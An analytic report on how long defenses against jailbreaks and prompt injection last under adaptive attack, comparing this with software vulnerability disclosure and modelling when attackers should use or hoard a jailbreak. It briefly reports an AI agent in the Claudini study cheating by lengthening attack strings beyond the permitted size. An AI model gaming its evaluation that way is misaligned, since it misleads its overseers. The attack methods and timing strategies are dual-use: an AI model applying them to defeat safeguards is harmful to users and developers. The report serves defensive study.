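| MELON | July 2025 | by October 2025 | 3 months | 95% |

These dates are rough. Several of the release dates come from conference papers or later versions, so the defenses may have been public for months already. Peng and colleagues reported in November 2024 that Circuit Breakers had been broken within hours of its release, but the conference that published it met in December, so the time to break would be negative if counted from the conference. The break dates could also be too late, because some of the same defenses may have been broken in the spring of 2025, when Zhan and colleagues published adaptive attacks on defenses for AI agents.

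A bigger problem is that for 11 of the 12 defenses, the interval is the defense's age in October 2025, so it mostly reflects when a capable team tried to break the defense. A defense published in July 2025 could not have an interval longer than three months, however good it was.

Ranking the defenses by the effort needed to break them almost reverses their ranking by how long they lasted. Spotlighting appears to have lasted 19 months, about six times as long as MetaSecAlign. But when the search succeeded, it typically needed 14 queries to get past Spotlighting on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 37 to get past MetaSecAlign. Spotlighting lasted longer because nobody had published an attack of this kind on it, though it might have held out somewhat longer against the tools of early 2024, since the search used Gemini 2.5 Pro to write its attacks and that model did not exist then.

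Defenses that nobody attacked make the average interval still harder to interpret. Suppose researchers publish 100 defenses, other researchers attack 12 of them a year later, and all 12 fail. The failure rate is 100%, with a lifetime of one year, if only the attacked defenses count, and 12% if the other 88 count as survivors. Neither figure is useful, because the 88 were never tested. Survival curves can handle cases that are no longer observed, but they assume those cases faced the same risk as the rest while under observation, and untested defenses faced none.

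Attackers also prefer well-known defenses with public code, so an obscure or awkward defense can look durable because it is tedious to test. The selection in *The Attacker Moves Second* instead makes defenses look weaker as a group. It excludes designs such as CaMeL, in which an agent settles its plan before reading any untrusted text, because planted instructions were guaranteed to fail in most of the chosen scenarios. Such designs suit fewer tasks, but they are still defenses, so the paper's "12 out of 12" result overstates the share of all defenses that fail.

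The query counts need similar care, because leaving out failed attacks makes a defense look easier to break than it was. On GPT-5 Mini with Spotlighting, the median successful attack took about 74 queries, but in more than half of the scenarios the search failed after 800 queries. The median over all scenarios is therefore above 800, at least ten times the median for successful attacks.

### Fifteen rounds instead of one

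How long an attacker keeps trying can matter more than which model is under attack. Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026) built 21 scenarios for *Adaptive Adversaries* in which a model has a task and a rule to follow, such as protecting a password or judging a paper on its merits. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each played both attacker and defender, in 945 battles. The attacker had up to 15 rounds and saw the defender's earlier answers, while the defender had no memory of earlier rounds.

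In the first round, attacks succeeded 0% of the time against Opus and GPT-5.4 and 1% against Gemini, so a one-round test would have made all three models look nearly perfect. By the fifteenth round, the rates had reached 7.9% for Opus, 9.5% for GPT-5.4 and 16.8% for Gemini, and they were still rising. In the conference abstract, Jain and colleagues give slightly higher fifteenth-round rates, from 8.3% to 19.0%.

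Repetition alone would have produced some of this rise. Jain and colleagues checked this on three scenarios by letting only some attackers see their earlier attempts. With 15 attempts each, the attackers that could see their history won 13 of 36 battles and the others won none. At least in those scenarios, learning from the defender's refusals therefore mattered far more than repetition.

The team also replayed the inputs from 62 successful battles. The inputs worked again in 67% of trials on the same model and in 12% on a different model. Publishing a transcript thus helps other attackers considerably against the model it was written for but little against other models. Because a third of the replays on the same model failed, one failed retest of an old jailbreak is poor evidence that the model has been patched.

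Even simple defenses reduced the success of these adaptive attackers. Letting the defender remember earlier rounds cut attack success from 57% to 31%. In another experiment, adding one paragraph that told the defender to trust its original task over later additions that contradict it cut success from 41% to 26% overall, but the effect depended heavily on the attack. In two scenarios involving fake authority, the attackers' wins fell from 13 and 10 out of 45 to zero. In the scenario with a secret to protect, they stayed at 18 out of 45. Zero wins in 45 battles is compatible with a true rate of up to about 8%, and an attacker with more rounds might find a way around the added paragraph.

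### Attack methods designed by AI agents

The long intervals in the table partly reflect a shortage of experts, because an expert used to have to study each defense and write an adaptive attack against it. *Claudini* (2026) automated much of that work by giving AI agents, mainly Claude Opus 4.6, the code for 33 published methods that optimize attack strings. An agent could see how well each method had scored. It then proposed a new method, tested it within a fixed computing budget, looked at the result and tried again, usually for about 100 rounds with little or no human help.

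The first target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open-weight filter from OpenAI. The best published method got past it on 48% of 40 held-out requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and the agents' best method on 80%. In a second experiment, the agents developed methods on three small, unrelated models, and the researchers then tried those methods on MetaSecAlign. The best ones succeeded in all 50 test cases, compared with 82% for the strongest published method after automatic tuning. None of the agents had worked on MetaSecAlign or on prompt injection. Each of these attacks had a budget of 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations, about an hour of computation for one modern AI chip, although designing the methods took much more computation.

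The agents relied heavily on published attacks and did much worse when they started with only one old method. The researchers measured progress by a loss, which is lower when a method comes closer to forcing the text the attacker wants. Opus 4.6 reached a loss of 0.12 with all 33 methods and 2.12 with one. GPT-5.5 reached 1.06 with all 33 and 6.03 with one. The agents mostly combined parts of existing methods and tuned the settings, and they rarely invented anything.

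A published attack can stay useful to attackers after it has stopped working. Even if developers have blocked every string that an old method produces, an agent can still combine one part of the method with another. Retesting the original attack would not reveal this, since it would only show a success rate of zero.

Publishing a method's description but withholding its code would probably delay a determined attacker by very little. The agents in *Jailbreak Foundry*, which were assigned to work from published papers, turned a paper into working code in 28 minutes on average. The agents with only one method fell far short, even though they had internet access and one of them found and used another published method. However, nobody had told them to search the literature.

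*Claudini* offers limited evidence about hosted models because its methods need access to a model's weights, so they apply directly only to open-weight models and defenses. The agents also cheated. In one run, after running out of legitimate ideas, the agent lengthened the attack string beyond the permitted size and searched for lucky starting points, which improved its training score but not its results on new requests. *Claudini* describes its results as a lower bound on what research agents can do, which seems fair because stronger models have since come out.

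In February 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) announced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, a different automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended hosted systems. For open-weight defenses, at least, the time between publication and a serious adaptive attack could plausibly shrink from months to days, because such an attack no longer depends on an expert having the time.

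### Expert hours on deployed models

Deployed models are harder to break than most of the 12 published defenses because their developers can combine several safeguards and change them at any time. The best-known measurement is AISI's comparison of two models, one of which took 10 minutes to break and the other more than seven hours. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, adds that both tests concerned biological misuse and that the second model required a new universal jailbreak.

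Later figures don't continue the rise:

| Model | Type of request | Expert time to a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier model, 2024–2025 | Biological | 10 minutes |
| Model released six months later | Biological | over 7 hours |
| GPT-5.5, spring 2026 | Cyber | 6 hours |
| GPT-5.6, before its 2026 launch | Cyber | "within hours" for some |

The GPT-5.5 figure comes from the technology news site The Decoder, which reports that the jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but AISI could not verify the final version. According to the security company Penligent's summary of OpenAI's safety documentation for GPT-5.6, AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch. OpenAI reproduced and blocked the specific attacks, but AISI expected further work to turn up similar ones.

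Defenses may well have kept improving in 2025. The later tests cover cyber requests, which are harder to filter because so many have honest uses. The attackers have also improved. Davies says his team has developed more sophisticated attacks each time defenders made progress. If a better team still needs six or seven hours, the defense must have improved too. Hours of expert time depend on both the attackers' skill and the defense's strength, so they can't show how much either has changed.

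An outsider would also need more time than these hours. For its 2025 work on biological safeguards, OpenAI gave AISI unreleased prototypes, versions of the model with some safeguards removed, and the reasoning of its misuse monitors. It also switched off some protections so the testers could attack the others separately. A criminal has no such access and risks losing the account with every attempt. AISI expects a novice to need far longer than its experts.

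Defenses can also be measured by how much it costs to break them. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that its testers could reliably jailbreak Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood their attacks. AISI's results for GPT-5.6 suggest that a stronger team might have jailbroken GPT-5.6 Sol too.

A defense can also weaken because the model it protects improves. AISI gives the example of an attacker who talks to a capable model in a language or code that the weaker monitoring model can't follow. A new model release can therefore make a monitor easier to evade even if the monitor hasn't changed and nobody has published an attack on it. In AISI's data, capability explained only about 10% of the variation in how well models resist attacks, which supports Davies's view that company investment matters more.

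OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU hours, equivalent to one chip running for about 80 years, to search automatically for universal jailbreaks in its GPT-5.6 models.

### Training a filter on one example

If every defense eventually breaks, a developer can instead try to recover quickly. Peng and colleagues tested this in 2024 with six jailbreak techniques, including ciphers, many-shot jailbreaking and the automated search method PAIR. They gave the defender one successful example of each. A language model then made 1,000 attempts per technique to write variants of the example aimed at other harmful requests, and the researchers trained a filter on the resulting variants and ordinary messages.

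Across three target models, the retrained filter cut the success rate of new attacks using the same techniques by 99.6%, and that of modified versions, such as those with a different cipher or added misspellings, by 93.6%. The refusal rate for ordinary messages rose only slightly. Most of the benefit came from the generated variants. When the researchers trained the filter on the original examples alone, attacks succeeded 12% of the time on average, compared with 1.3% with all the variants.

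The gap between 240-fold and 15-fold is a good measure of how much the filter had learned the examples rather than the technique. The difference is clearer in a simpler defense that uses rules to match patterns of text. These rules also blocked the original techniques well after one example, but they did much worse on the modified versions. OpenAI's 2023 safeguard for GPT-3.5 had the same weakness, since rewording could partly undo it.

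These results measure how well a filter works once the developer has an example, but not how long it takes to get one. Peng and colleagues assumed that the developer could recognize a harmful answer soon after the model gave it. An attacker who uses a jailbreak rarely, or only on requests that the monitors don't flag as dangerous, might avoid detection for a long time. The researchers also chose the modified versions themselves, before the filter existed. They acknowledge that attackers who knew how the system worked might design attacks to evade it, but left that for later research. By the standard of *The Attacker Moves Second*, the 93.6% is therefore a static result, and an adaptive attacker would probably do better.

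Later work supports the general idea but doesn't close that gap. The weekly retraining in *JailbreaksOverTime* kept a detector current with familiar techniques but not with new ones, and Anthropic's new classifier for Fable 5 almost always blocked the one technique it targeted. *Gandalf the Red* analyzed 279,000 attacks from an online game in which players try to trick a model. It found that layering defenses, adapting them to attackers, and limiting what an application can do were all effective. It also found that some safeguards make a model less useful even when they don't block anything, so the refusal rate alone may understate how much usefulness ordinary users lose to rapid patching.

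### Whether one break means failure

Nasr and colleagues don't consider a defense robust if any adaptive attack defeats it. They gave their attackers a lot of computing power because they wanted to test whether each defense could be broken, not how hard it was to break. In their view, a defense doesn't provide real security if an attacker can break it in a day on a cluster of rented chips. Cryptographers use a similar standard, which suits their field because a good cipher would take longer to break than anyone could wait.

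No language model meets that standard, so it can't be used to tell a good defense from a bad one. AISI argues that strong safeguards on the most capable models can still delay misuse while society prepares for it. OpenAI similarly argues that severe harm requires a chain of successful steps, and it designed GPT-5.6's safeguards to stop an attacker who has already completed one of them. Nasr and colleagues concede that filters are useful against unsophisticated attackers.

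In the human competition, MELON cut the share of successful submissions against one version of Gemini 2.5 Pro from 11.1% to 0.4%. It still failed by the stricter of the two standards, because somebody succeeded. But at those rates an attacker needs about 250 attempts on average instead of 9, and a company that can see those attempts has far more chances to notice and ban the attacker.

How much a published jailbreak weakens a defense depends on whether each new attacker has to repeat the work of finding it. Laboratories rate safes by how many minutes they resist an expert with tools. A safe design is still useful after an expert has opened one, because a burglar has to spend the same time on the next safe. But a jailbreak that took seven hours to find may take only a few minutes to copy. Breaking the defense independently would still take seven hours, but almost nobody has to do that once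 the finder publishes the jailbreak.

How quickly the developer patches then decides what the cost is worth. Suppose an attacker starts looking for a new jailbreak whenever the old one stops working. If finding one takes S hours and the developer takes R hours to block it, the attacker has a working jailbreak for this share of the time:

R / (R + S)

If the attacker's search time S is seven hours and the developer patches each jailbreak after a week, the attacker has a working jailbreak 96% of the time, so the defense hardly matters. If the developer patches after one hour, the share falls to 12.5%. To keep the attacker without a working jailbreak more than half the time, the developer has to patch faster than the attacker can search. These figures assume that each patch stops the whole technique and not only the known prompts. If the attacker can get around a patch by rewording the prompt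 for ten minutes, patching after one hour still leaves a working jailbreak 86% of the time.

Peng and colleagues limit their proposal for rapid patching to cases where each failure does little damage, or where an attacker needs long access to a jailbroken model, as someone running a fraud might. If a single answer could supply the missing step for a weapon, blocking the jailbreak an hour later is too late. The defense has then failed at the first break, even if that break took seven hours and was never published.

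## What disclosure did to patching and exploitation in ordinary software

Software developers have raced for decades to fix flaws before attackers exploit them, and researchers have measured much of that race. Publication deadlines seem to get flaws fixed sooner, but publication also attracts attackers. AI models now find flaws and turn patches into exploits so quickly that secrecy protects users less than it used to. Some of this evidence applies to jailbreaks, but jailbreaks differ from software flaws in several important ways.

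### From discovery to attack

A vulnerability is a flaw in a program that lets an attacker make it do something it shouldn't, such as run the attacker's own code. An exploit is the input or program that takes advantage of the flaw. *How Open Should Open Source Be?* (Barth, Li and colleagues, 2011) describes how Mozilla handled vulnerabilities in its Firefox browser. When someone reported a vulnerability, Mozilla kept the report private. A programmer then wrote a patch and added it to the public source code. Mozilla later shipped the patch in a new release and usually announced the vulnerability at the same time. Users were protected only after they installed the update.

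Attackers can exploit a flaw at any of these stages. Security researchers call an attack a zero-day if it exploits a flaw before the developer knows about it, and an N-day if the flaw is already public and the attack targets people who haven't installed the patch.

A patch can reveal a flaw before anyone announces it. Firefox's programmers made more than 14,000 changes to the code over about a year, of which 125 fixed vulnerabilities, and Mozilla relied on attackers not finding those few. But many changes cited a bug report by number, and a locked report meant a security problem. Barth and colleagues found that an attacker could have spotted a new security patch this way on 260 of 300 days. Mozilla then began to disguise the descriptions, so the researchers trained a standard machine-learning program on other clues, such as who wrote the change. An attacker who checked the program's top two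 suggestions each day would have exposed users for an extra 148 days out of 229. The simulation didn't test whether the attacker could turn the patches into exploits.

### Whether disclosure speeds up patching

*An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) estimated that disclosing a flaw made its vendor nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch on any given day. It used records from the CERT Coordination Center and SecurityFocus, a website that listed flaws.

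That estimate may depend heavily on the statistical model. The Shape of Code blog post *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (2016) reanalyzed the team's released data on flaws from 2001 to 2003. In the raw data, vendors took longer to patch publicly disclosed flaws than privately reported ones. The post suggests this is because people report the most dangerous flaws privately and vendors fix those first. But after adjusting for severity and other factors, it concludes that patches took about 35% longer for privately reported flaws than for publicly disclosed ones.

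The post seems to misinterpret the sign of its model's coefficients. In a model of this kind, a positive coefficient means that patches arrive sooner, and the average coefficient for private reporting is positive. For a flaw of average severity, the fitted equation implies that the daily chance of a patch was 2.8 times as high under private reporting as under public disclosure in 2001, 1.4 times as high in 2002 and 0.7 times as high in 2003. Public disclosure was therefore associated with faster patching only in 2003. The model explains little of the variation, so it doesn't refute Arora and colleagues, but it does make their estimate less certain.

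The evidence is better for the threat of publication. Project Zero (2019), a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, gives vendors a deadline and then publishes the details. Its researchers had previously let vendors choose the publication date for more than a decade, and many fixes took over six months, while some never came. By July 2025, vendors had fixed 95.5% of 2,131 flaws in time under the deadline. Since 2015, they have fixed about 85% within the standard 90 days and another 12% in a 14-day extension, which Project Zero grants only when a fix is nearly ready. This suggests that many vendors work to the deadline.

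The average time to a fix also fell, from 67 days for flaws reported in 2019 to 52 days for those reported in 2021, according to Schoen (2022). The samples are small and lack a control group of similar reports without a deadline. Part of the fall may also have come from changes in which software Project Zero examined. Some vendors have prioritized Project Zero's reports over other people's, so part of the gain may have come from delaying fixes for flaws that nobody threatened to publish.

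Schoen's figures for open-source browsers separate the time needed to write a patch from the time needed to ship it:

| Browser | Flaws | Report to public patch | Public patch to release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 40 | 5.3 days | 24.6 days |
| Firefox | 8 | 16.6 days | 21.1 days |
| WebKit (used in Safari) | 27 | 11.6 days | 61.1 days |
| All | 75 | 8.8 days | 37.3 days |

Writing the patch took less than a fifth of the total time. For most of the remaining time, the fix was public but users could not yet install it.

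Project Zero is shortening the time it gives vendors to fix flaws before it publishes the details. It currently publishes 90 days after reporting a flaw, whether or not a fix exists. *Policy and Disclosure* (Silvanovich, 2026) announced on November 13, 2026 that this period will fall to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028. Project Zero's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* allows seven days for flaws already under attack. Vendors had warned that an immediate cut would expose users while companies were still learning to patch faster. Their worry is reasonable, since fixes took an average of 61 days between 2019 and 2021, about twice the deadline planned for 2028.

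Three days later, Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) announced a similar change for flaws the company finds in other people's software. In January 2027, the company's deadline will fall from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for the rest. Once a patch exists, Anthropic will still wait 30 days before publishing full technical details, so that users have time to install the patch. Project Zero used to do the same but has stopped. Silvanovich argues that attackers can work out the details from the patch almost at once, so the delay gives users a false sense of secrecy.

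### Whether disclosure attracts attackers

Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006), in *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, counted attempts to exploit 328 flaws on 14 honeypots, which are computers that researchers put online only to see who attacks them. The counts covered nine periods of about a week each between November 2002 and December 2003. Some of the flaws were still secret at the time, some were public without a patch, and others had patches.

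One study compared each flaw with itself over time and estimated that publishing a flaw added about 0.11 attacks per machine per day and that releasing a patch added a further 0.17. The first attack came an average of 40 days after publication for flaws without a patch and 16 days for those with one, so attackers seem to have been learning from the patches.

Another calculation in the same study estimates a much larger effect from publishing, 0.74 attacks per machine per day, and suggests that patching a public flaw reduces attacks. Nearly all of the 0.74 comes from the first three of eight comparisons between periods, each with a standard error of about 2. The average effect over the other five was close to zero. Attackers tried to exploit only 44 of the 328 flaws, so a few popular ones could determine the result. The study makes it plausible that disclosure attracts attackers but doesn't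 establish how many.

In *Before We Knew It*, Bilge and Dumitraş (2012) searched records from 11 million real-world computers running Symantec's security software for malicious files that had exploited a flaw before it became public. They found 18 such flaws, which attackers had been using for an average of 312 days before disclosure. After disclosure, the number of attacks rose by a factor of 2 to 100,000.

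Supporters of disclosure can point out from these results that secrecy left users exposed for most of a year without their knowledge. Opponents can reply that the secret attacks usually hit few machines, because wide use of a zero-day risks revealing it, and that disclosure let other attackers exploit the same flaws. The study could find only zero-days that someone eventually disclosed, so it did not measure how long the others lasted.

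A before-and-after comparison also doesn't show whether a different kind of disclosure would have done less harm. Mitra and Ransbotham (2015), in *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*, compared flaws published in full with flaws disclosed to a limited audience. Full disclosure led to earlier attacks that reached more potential targets, but it didn't change the total volume of attacks. Earlier attacks can still do more damage, since fewer users will have installed a patch. Full disclosure had a greater effect when many flaws became public at once, perhaps because attackers take advantage of busy defenders.

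### How long a secret keeps

Keeping a flaw secret protects users only if nobody else finds it. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017) studied more than 200 zero-day exploits from a private group that develops them. The flaws stayed unknown to the public for an average of 6.9 years after the group found them. In a typical year, outsiders found and disclosed about 5.7% of them. *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) used records of more than 4,300 flaws in software such as Chrome, Firefox and Android, and estimated that a second party rediscovers 15% to 20% of flaws within a year.

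The two studies counted different things. The private group wanted flaws that would stay secret and may have been better than most at finding obscure ones. *Taking Stock* used flaws reported to developers, often for a reward, and many of the people reporting them were searching the same popular programs with similar tools. Ablon and Bogart also counted a rediscovery only if it became public, so their data would not include a rival group that found the same flaw and kept quiet. A developer's records do show when two people report the same bug. The lower rate is probably more relevant to a government with a stock of exploits, and the higher rate to a researcher waiting for a browser company to finish a patch.

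*Taking Stock* found that 13.9% of the Android flaws had a second discoverer within 60 days. If rediscovery were equally likely every day, a rate of 20% a year would produce only 3.6% in that time. People seem to find the same flaw at around the same time, perhaps because they all start examining new code when it comes out. Shortening an embargo from 90 days to 30 may therefore avoid fewer rediscoveries than a steady 20% a year would suggest (a drop in the chance of rediscovery from 5.4% to 1.8%).

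Both studies predate AI models that can find flaws on their own. Project Zero now finds several vulnerabilities a week in programs where it used to find a few a year. Anthropic reports that rediscovery is increasing as models improve, which makes sense if many people run similar models on the same code. Anthropic gives no rate, so outsiders can't tell whether the older rediscovery estimate of 15% to 20% is now slightly too low or several times too low.

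### How quickly attackers exploit a patch

Turning a patch into an exploit used to take an expert days or weeks. The WannaCry attack of 2017 came 59 days after Microsoft released the patch for the flaw it used. In a 2020 analysis by the security company Mandiant, attackers took a month or more to exploit 16 of 25 flaws that were first exploited after a patch was released. Mandiant later reported that the average time to exploit such flaws fell from 63 days for 2018 and 2019 to 32 days for 2021 and 2022, and to five days for 2023. Recent averages can be too low because they leave out flaws that attackers have not yet exploited but eventually will.

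Published exploit code saves attackers much of the work. Dark Reading's *Botnets Send Exploits Within Days to Weeks After Published PoC* describes honeypots that recorded attacks on one network product within six days of the exploit code's release. Help Net Security's *The effectiveness of vulnerability disclosure and exploit development* covers research that found attackers were exploiting flaws faster than defenders were patching them in about nine of 15 months.

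In June 2026, Anthropic tested how far its models could get in turning security patches into exploits (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*). It gave several models 18 patches for Firefox's JavaScript engine, the part of the browser that runs code from websites. For each patch, a model received the changed code and copies of the program from before and after the fix, but no internet access. The model first had to crash the old version without crashing the new one, to show it had found the right flaw. It then had to turn the crash into a working exploit that read a secret file the engine should not have been able to reach.

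Claude Mythos Preview, then the company's most capable model, caused the right crash for 14 of the 18 patches and built working exploits for eight. The first exploit took just under an hour, and all eight took about 12 hours. Mozilla released the fix for the first exploited flaw to users 18 days after the fix's code became public. Opus 4.8 caused 11 crashes and built two exploits, while the older Opus 4.5 caused two crashes and built no exploits.

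The team then tried 21 patches for the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system. The kernel's source code is not public, so Mythos Preview worked from the compiled program. It caused crashes for 18 of the patches within six hours. For eight, it built exploits that gave an ordinary user full control of the computer, at an average cost of about $2,000. None of the other models produced a full exploit. By comparison, Microsoft's automatic update service typically takes seven days to offer a patch to 90% of the devices enrolled in it.

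These tests left out some of the work in a real attack. Xiao and colleagues told the models which changes fixed security flaws, although the earlier Firefox research suggests attackers could find many of those changes themselves. The browser exploits worked on the JavaScript engine alone, and a real attacker would usually have to escape the browser's other protections too. The Windows exploits need an attacker who can already run programs on the machine. The reported times are each model's fastest of three attempts per flaw.

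Silvanovich now treats the time from patch to exploit as zero, calling this a reasonable but imperfect model of attackers. That is too pessimistic for a randomly chosen patch, because even Mythos Preview failed to build exploits for more than half of the patches it received. But an attacker can use whichever of a month's patches yields an exploit first.

### What carries over to jailbreaks

A developer can fix a hosted model much faster than it can fix a browser. In Schoen's data, a finished patch took an average of 37 days to ship, and users then still had to install it. Hosted models have no installation delay, so developers can patch jailbreaks faster than the software record suggests. They can still cause delays themselves, as OpenAI did when it left the default GPT-3.5 name pointing to an older snapshot.

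A patch to a hosted model also helps attackers less than a patch to ordinary software. When Mozilla publishes a fix, attackers can read the code and attack everyone who hasn't updated. A developer that retrains a hosted model or changes a filter doesn't publish the change. Attackers can still learn something by sending old jailbreaks and seeing which ones fail, much as researchers inferred OpenAI's unannounced GPT-3.5 safeguard. But by then the service has no unpatched copies left to attack, unless the developer still offers older snapshots. Attacks on a single hosted model therefore have no close counterpart to the exploits that Xiao and colleagues' models built from patches.

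Jailbreak patches are harder to verify than software patches. A programmer who finds that a program never checks the length of an input can add the check and test it, although Project Zero has seen several software patches that missed part of a flaw or introduced a new one. A jailbreak has no single faulty line to correct, and automatic rewording partly undid OpenAI's 2023 block on popular prompts. A figure like Project Zero's 95.5% would mean little for jailbreaks unless someone tested each fix against paraphrases and variations on the technique.

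Project Zero's main argument for publishing unfixed flaws is that a few such reports help attackers very little. Each report usually describes only one part of a longer attack, and anyone skilled enough to build the rest could probably have found another flaw anyway. This argument applies poorly to jailbreaks, because a working jailbreak prompt is already a complete attack that anyone can copy. A paper that describes a technique without its prompts is closer to a Project Zero report, but AI agents can now turn such papers into working attacks, just as they can turn patches into exploits. For both software and jailbreaks, AI weakens the case for publishing unfixed flaws, but it also weakens the case for keeping them secret, because someone else is more likely to find them.

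Publishing a software flaw also helps potential victims more directly than publishing a jailbreak does. People who learn of an unpatched flaw in their browser can switch to another one until the fix arrives. The likely victims of a jailbreak, such as the targets of a fraud written with a chatbot's help, often don't use the model and can't protect themselves by reading about the jailbreak. Publication helps them only if it makes the developer act. Prompt injection is more like an ordinary software flaw in this respect, because a company that learns of an attack on its AI agent can restrict what the agent may do.

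One jailbreak technique often works on several developers' models, which makes it difficult to choose a publication date. Software has a related problem when many products include the same component. Willis (2025) calls the delay between a supplier's fix and its arrival in those products the "upstream patch gap". To shorten this gap, Project Zero announces a flaw report within about a week of making it, naming the product but giving no technical details. Companies that use the component then know to look out for a fix.

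When a jailbreak works on several developers' models, no supplier can write one fix for everyone, so each developer has to train its own model or filter. If the finder publishes as soon as one developer has finished, the others are exposed. Spectre and Meltdown, processor flaws that affected several manufacturers, may be a better comparison. Project Zero extended its disclosure deadline for them to 216 days. It has granted only five exceptions in 12 years, but jailbreaks that affect several developers are common. Waiting for the slowest developer every time would mean long embargoes, during which someone else could find the same technique.

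How often people would rediscover a jailbreak depends on what counts as the same jailbreak. Two people will rarely write an identical prompt, but they may easily both think of hiding a request in a cipher, so rediscovery should be much more common for techniques than for prompts. The underlying weakness may already be common knowledge. Of the two software studies, *Taking Stock* is probably the better guide for techniques, since thousands of people attack the same few models with similar ideas and tools. Its figure of 15% to 20% could easily be too low for them. Developers could find out by checking how many of the reports they receive describe a technique they already know.

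Downloaded copies of open-weight models resemble software that nobody updates. Xiao and colleagues note that N-days have done most of their harm on systems that are slow or difficult to patch, such as medical devices and industrial equipment. A hospital with an outdated scanner is a potential victim and would install a safe update if it could, but someone who keeps an old model to misuse it has no reason to replace it with a safer version, however quickly the developer releases one. A business that runs an old open-weight model in its customer service is more like the hospital, because a published prompt injection that works on the model leaves the business exposed until it installs a newer version or adds its own filter.

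## Models of when to use, disclose or withhold an attack

An attacker who finds a jailbreak can use it at once or save it for a more capable model. A researcher who finds the same jailbreak can publish it immediately, report it privately before publishing, or tell nobody. Both decisions depend on how long the jailbreak would last and who else would find it, and nobody has measured either well. Simple mathematical models show which of these missing measurements would change the decision, although they can't supply them.

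### An attacker who can wait

*Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)*, an essay from July 2026, imagines an attacker with one strong jailbreak who must choose how many months, Δ, to wait before using it. The chance that it still works halves every h months, because the developer may improve its filters, someone else may find and report the jailbreak, or it may fail on the next model. Meanwhile, models become more capable, which makes the jailbreak worth more. Capability doubles every τ months, and each doubling adds the same amount of value. A jailbreak that would earn a criminal $100 today would earn $200 after one doubling and $300 after two. Compared with using it today, the expected value of waiting is

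U(Δ) = 2^(−Δ/h) × (1 + Δ/τ)

To find the best delay, take the logarithm of U, differentiate it with respect to Δ and set the result to zero:

1 / (τ + Δ) − ln 2 / h = 0

Here 1/(τ + Δ) is the monthly growth of the jailbreak's value as a proportion of what it is already worth, and ln 2/h is the monthly rate at which it stops working. Growth slows in proportion as the value builds up, so the attacker should wait until the two rates are equal:

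Δ* = max(0, h / ln 2 − τ)

The essay uses 4.3 months for τ. This figure comes from METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, and refers to the length of the tasks that models can complete. Waiting is then worthwhile only if the half-life exceeds 4.3 × ln 2, or about 3 months.

| Half-life of the jailbreak | Best delay | Chance it still works by then | Expected value (use today = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
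| 2 months | none | 100% | 1.00 |
| 6 months | 4.4 months | 60% | 1.22 |
| 12 months | 13 months | 47% | 1.90 |
| 24 months | 30 months | 42% | 3.35 |

With a half-life of six months, an attacker who waits takes a 40% risk of ending up with nothing for an average gain of 22%. Many criminals would presumably take the money now. Waiting is much more tempting if the half-life is a year or more.

Capability may now be growing faster than the essay assumed. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 times when it includes other companies' models. If τ fell by half, an attacker whose jailbreak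 has a six-month half-life would wait 6.5 months instead of 4.4. METR's newest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that capabilities are getting harder to measure.

The half-life h affects the best delay more than τ does, since adding a month to h lengthens the delay by 1.4 months, while cutting a month from τ lengthens it by one. But nobody knows h, because the retests described earlier covered published jailbreaks and the attacker's is secret.

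### How the assumptions change the answer

The delays depend heavily on the assumption that a jailbreak's value grows linearly, which the essay's author concedes may be wrong in either direction. If the value doubled with each doubling of capability, the attacker would use the jailbreak at once if its half-life h were below 4.3 months and wait forever if h were longer. If the value stopped growing after one doubling of capability, an attacker whose jailbreak had a 12-month half-life would wait 4.3 months instead of 13. The essay also cites an estimated median life of about five years for secret software exploits. With that as the half-life, the formula gives a wait of almost seven years, which is hard to believe.

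Model capability also increases with each release, which is when a jailbreak is most likely to fail, as most of the popular prompts did on the November 2023 snapshot of GPT-3.5. The formula instead treats the gain from waiting and the risk of failure as spread evenly over time. If the next model would double the jailbreak's value, waiting is worthwhile only if the jailbreak has a better than even chance of working on that model.

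The formula's fixed half-life allows for someone else finding the jailbreak, but not for competing attackers changing their plans in response to each other. Suppose a jailbreak's half-life would be 12 months from developers' efforts alone, and six months from the chance alone that rivals who hold the same jailbreak will use and expose it. The two rates of loss add up, so the combined half-life is four months and the best delay drops from 13 months to about six weeks. Rivals who reason the same way will also use the jailbreak sooner, which shortens the half-life further.

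Finally, the formula gives the attacker only one use. The essay's text mentions that using a jailbreak makes it easier to discover, but nothing in the formula represents how much easier. An older model does. Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, studied when a country should use a secret way into a rival's computers. They call the chance that an unused exploit still works a year later its persistence, P, and the chance that a used one does its stealth, S. The stakes vary unpredictably from year to year, and the country acts only when they reach a chosen threshold. The exploit's value V is then

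V = q(G + wSV) + (1 − q)wPV

where q is the chance that the stakes reach the threshold in a given year, G is the average gain when they do, and w discounts next year's gains.

Axelrod and Iliev illustrate this with stakes set by the roll of a die, a discount of 10% a year and a persistence of 0.8. If the stealth is only 0.1, the country should wait for a roll of 3 or more. If it is 0.8, using the exploit does not shorten its expected life, so the country should use it every year. The case for waiting is stronger when persistence is high and weaker when stealth is high. When the stakes never change, the best policy is to start at once and continue for as long as possible, which they expect of criminals who sell stolen card details.

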